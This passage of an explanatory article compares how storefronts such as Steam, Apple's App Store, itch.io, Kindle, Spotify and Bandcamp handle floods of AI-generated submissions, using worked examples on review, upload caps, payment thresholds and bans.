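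About 70% of the developers who answered a poll by Probably a Game said the delays had affected their plans, though the poll was small and people with a problem were more likely to answer it. Experienced developers found it easier to cope. One who was preparing a fourth Steam game usually submitted early and advised others that the version they send doesn't have to be finished, which first-time developers are less likely to know.

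### What Apple polices

According to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, Apple also has a person review every app before release, with growing help from AI tools. In spring 2026, Apple said it had handled more than 200,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, with an average review time of 1.5 days. Elon Musk had called the delays "ridiculous", but Apple denied that reviews were getting slower.

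Apple's denial is plausible. The 2.4 million submissions it received over 12 weeks were about ten times the number of new apps released in the first quarter, so most must have been updates or repeat attempts. The surge in new apps added only about 4% to the weekly total. Valve checks a game before release but not every later update, so a surge in new games adds directly to its review queue.

Apple's review guidelines bar developers from submitting many versions of one app, and from adding to crowded categories such as flashlights and fortune telling unless the app offers something unique. The rules apply to the app itself, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They also exclude well-made flashlight apps that offer nothing unique. New releases still doubled in the first half of 2026, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without the rules.

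This review is separate from Apple's dispute over apps that build other apps, though people often confuse the two. Apple has removed or blocked updates to several of these app builders, including Replit and Anything. It objects that they can generate code that changes the purpose of the app itself, which it doesn't allow. The rule doesn't apply to someone who vibe-codes an app on a computer and submits it in the ordinary way, so the action against Replit and Anything is little evidence of Apple's attitude to AI-generated apps in the App Store.

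### Ranking, and the cancelled festival

Giardino's colleague Marc Wilkinson explained why October's Next Fest had looked so bad at the start. In the first days, Valve picks the games it shows partly at random, which stops people from manipulating early visibility, and then it switches to more personal recommendations. Wilkinson said Valve accepts that "some low-quality games get exposed" as a result.

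Some randomness is hard to avoid, because Valve can't know how players will respond to a demo until some of them have seen it. Suppose that 2,000 of October's 7,300 demos are good and the rest are poor, and that 5% of players who see a good demo try it, compared with 1% for a poor one. Suppose also that Steam shows each demo to 100 random players and keeps promoting it if at least three of them try it.

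About 88% of good demos and only 8% of poor ones pass this test, so 81% of the demos that Steam then promotes are good. But 73% of what players see during the test is poor, which is roughly what people complained about. About 240 good demos also fail by bad luck. Showing each demo to more players would let some of these pass, but players would then see even more poor demos. Each added title also makes the test longer.

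A click-based test also favours whatever looks appealing at first sight. A clone of *Needle In A Haystack Simulator* would probably pass easily, because players already want the game it copies.

On November 30 Valve cancelled the Next Fest scheduled for February 22 to March 1, 2027. In *An update on February 2027 Next Fest* (2026), it said it wanted time "to make improvements for future Next Fests". According to GamesRadar+'s *Valve can't handle all the games coming to Steam*, Valve said the increase in games, demos and DLC had significantly delayed its reviews. For the June festival it plans personal recommendations from the first day, "a measured amount of randomness" and better tools for browsing by theme and genre. Valve did not mention AI directly.

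If those changes work, players will see fewer poor demos and new developers will still get a chance. Meanwhile, the delay costs developers money. *Steam Next Fest February 2027 Cancelled by Valve* (Aurum, 2026) reports that some had already been registering for February and that Valve is not holding a replacement event. The next festival starts on June 14, 16 weeks later. A studio that spends $5,000 a month would spend about $18,000 more by waiting for it, while a cloner with no staff and no launch plan would lose almost nothing.

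### Caps on uploads

In September 2023, Amazon limited authors to three new Kindle titles a day. It said that the limit would affect few publishers and that those affected could ask for an exception.

Kindle's limit of three new books a day allows an account to publish 1,095 a year. Coral Hart's 370 novels in 20 months averaged well under one a day. Kindle authors were releasing more than 300,000 ebooks a month by late 2025, and about 3,300 accounts publishing at the limit could have produced all of them. The cap can stop someone from uploading thousands of files overnight, but it has not stopped the growth in new books.

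A cap of two books a month would restrict Hart and hardly affect a novelist who writes without AI. But it would hurt authors who republish old work. Jess Michaels has released 117 historical romances since 1999, and at two a month she would need nearly five years to add them all to a new shop. Amazon could exempt existing books, but somebody would have to check the claims.

Valve lets each game take part in only one Steam Next Fest, which stops a developer from bringing the same demo back every few months. The limit applies to each game, so a developer with ten clones can still enter all ten.

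### Deleting, hiding and refusing to pay

In November 2026 itch.io deleted what it called "a couple terabytes of AI slop", according to GamesRadar+'s *As Steam struggles with clones*. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, complained in particular about badly optimised AI-generated 3D models, which are large files. Because project sizes vary widely, the total doesn't show how many projects itch.io removed.

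Itch.io also said it would leave bulk AI spam out of its index. Anyone with the link can still open an unindexed project's page, but the project doesn't appear when people browse. *Content creator quality guidelines*, the shop's own rules, require a project to represent itself accurately to qualify for indexing. Hiding a project by mistake does less damage than deleting it, and the shop can reverse it. But for an unknown maker, being left out of the index can have the same effect as deletion.

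Users can now filter AI work out of itch.io's search results. The filter depends on makers' disclosures, which itch.io first required for asset packs and now also requires for tabletop games, books, comics and soundtracks.

In the forum thread *prevent itchio from ai slop*, one user had argued that low-effort work would not be a problem on itch.io. The site doesn't pay for traffic, so spam earns nothing unless somebody buys it. The reasoning is good, but uploads doubled anyway. If uploading is free, even a tiny chance of a sale is enough reason to upload, and some people may just enjoy putting their work online.

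Payment matters more in music, where a streaming service pays for each play. Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. If a stream pays a third of a cent, a spammer with 10,000 tracks, each streamed 500 times a year, would earn about $16,700 a year without this threshold and nothing with it. A band with 12 songs, each also streamed 500 times a year, would lose $20 a year.

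The threshold therefore hurts people who release many works hoping a few will succeed, while Steam's fee affects them little. But a spammer who uses bots as listeners can concentrate the same five million plays on 5,000 tracks and get paid for all of them. Spotify doesn't ban AI music, but it does remove spam tracks, and said in September 2025 that it had deleted more than 75 million of them in a year.

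Deezer leaves fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it doesn't pay for streams it judges fraudulent. Listeners can still search for these tracks and play them, but someone who has put real work into one loses the main route to new listeners, however good the track is.

### Bans on AI work

In January 2026 Bandcamp, where listeners buy music directly from artists, banned music that is wholly or substantially AI-generated. It asked users to report such music and reserved the right to remove tracks on suspicion alone.

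Removing work on suspicion becomes less fair as a ban on AI work succeeds, because a larger share of the removals are mistakes. Suppose a shop has 1,000 new albums and a detector that catches 90% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 300 albums are AI-generated, the shop removes 270 of them and seven made by people, so about one removal in 40 is a mistake. If the ban then reduces the number of AI albums to 50, the shop removes 45 of them and nine or ten made by people, so about one removal in six is a mistake. The shop wrongly removes only two or three more albums than before, but a musician who disputes a removal is much more likely to be right.

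A shop can also apply a ban inconsistently. The developer whose game Valve refused twice in 2023 complained that Valve had no "standard approach", according to TechPowerUp. A ban's scope can be hard to define too. Bandcamp moderators, for example, could reasonably disagree about whether a singer's own voice over a generated backing track counts as substantially AI-generated.

Some itch.io users want a complete ban on generative AI (Kerr, 2026, *itch.io expands generative AI filtering as some users call for widespread ban*). The shop has declined and is treating the influx of "slop" games as a spam problem (Chan, 2026, *Itch.io frames inundation of "slop" games as spam problem*). Girdwood reports that DriveThruRPG and Roll20, which sell tabletop role-playing games, refuse AI art sold on its own but allow disclosed AI material inside a larger product. This compromise makes sense because an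 image generator can make a picture in seconds, while a rulebook that includes the picture may have taken a year.

### Awards, recommendations and game jams

Critics and award juries can judge a work by spending time with it, which shops mostly can't do, but there are too many candidates to try them all. Giving each of October's 7,300 demos 15 minutes would take one person about 46 working weeks, so any critic has to discard most of them unplayed, based on a screenshot or a friend's advice. Rejecting everything with an AI label would also save time, but it would exclude careful makers who used AI for a few textures.

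Awards can set stricter rules than shops because fewer people depend on them. When the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from *Clair Obscur*, the game stayed on sale. Removal from Steam would have ended most of its PC sales. Strict rules are also an imperfect filter for low-effort work, since this one excluded a game that few people considered low-effort.

Game jams also limit low-effort work. Organisers usually announce a theme at the start and give people a few days, so entrants can't easily submit something they already have. Other entrants then play and rate the games. Poor entries do little harm, because the games are free and short. But judges can infer less about skill from a game made to a deadline now that someone like Shikhar can build a 3D adventure in 24 hours with AI. Organisers can respond by banning AI, giving it a separate category or ignoring it. The jam whose players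 liked the openly labelled AI music evidently allowed it.

### Judging the tool or the result

Nearly all these rules judge how someone made a work, how good the result is, or how the maker behaves. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 games, half of which contain AI content. Of the 500 with AI, 250 are careless, and of the 500 without it, 100 are. The shop wants to reject the 350 careless games and accept the 650 careful ones. Bulk uploaders submitted 150 of the careless games and ten of the careful ones.

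| Rule | Careful games wrongly blocked | Careless games wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI, with every use detected | 250 | 100 |
| Ban on AI, with half of its users lying | 125 | 225 |
| A reviewer judges each game and is wrong 10% of the time | 65 | 35 |
| Limit on bulk uploads | 10 | 200 |

Even with perfect detection, the ban blocks the half of AI games that aren't careless. It keeps out less careless work when makers lie about using AI, and careless makers may be the most likely to lie. The limit on bulk uploads is the gentlest rule, but it lets in 200 of the 350 careless games. It is also easy to enforce, since a store can count uploads without playing the games, which may explain why itch.io chose to treat the problem as spam.

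Having a person review each game looks best in the table, and it wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. At an hour per game, Steam's November releases would have taken about 33 people a month to review, and that month's fees came to about $525,000. But if the proportions in the example held for Steam, a 10% error rate would mean refusing about 340 careful developers a month, some of them after years of work. Reviewers are also most likely to be wrong about unusual games, which look like failures until people learn how to play them.

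People who regard image generators as theft, however, would not count the 250 careful AI games as wrongly blocked. They want a rule against the tool even if the rule does nothing for quality. Neither a quality test nor an AI ban would resolve Holmér's complaint, because a clone can be polished or handmade. A storefront that wants to protect the developers of original games has to judge copying directly.
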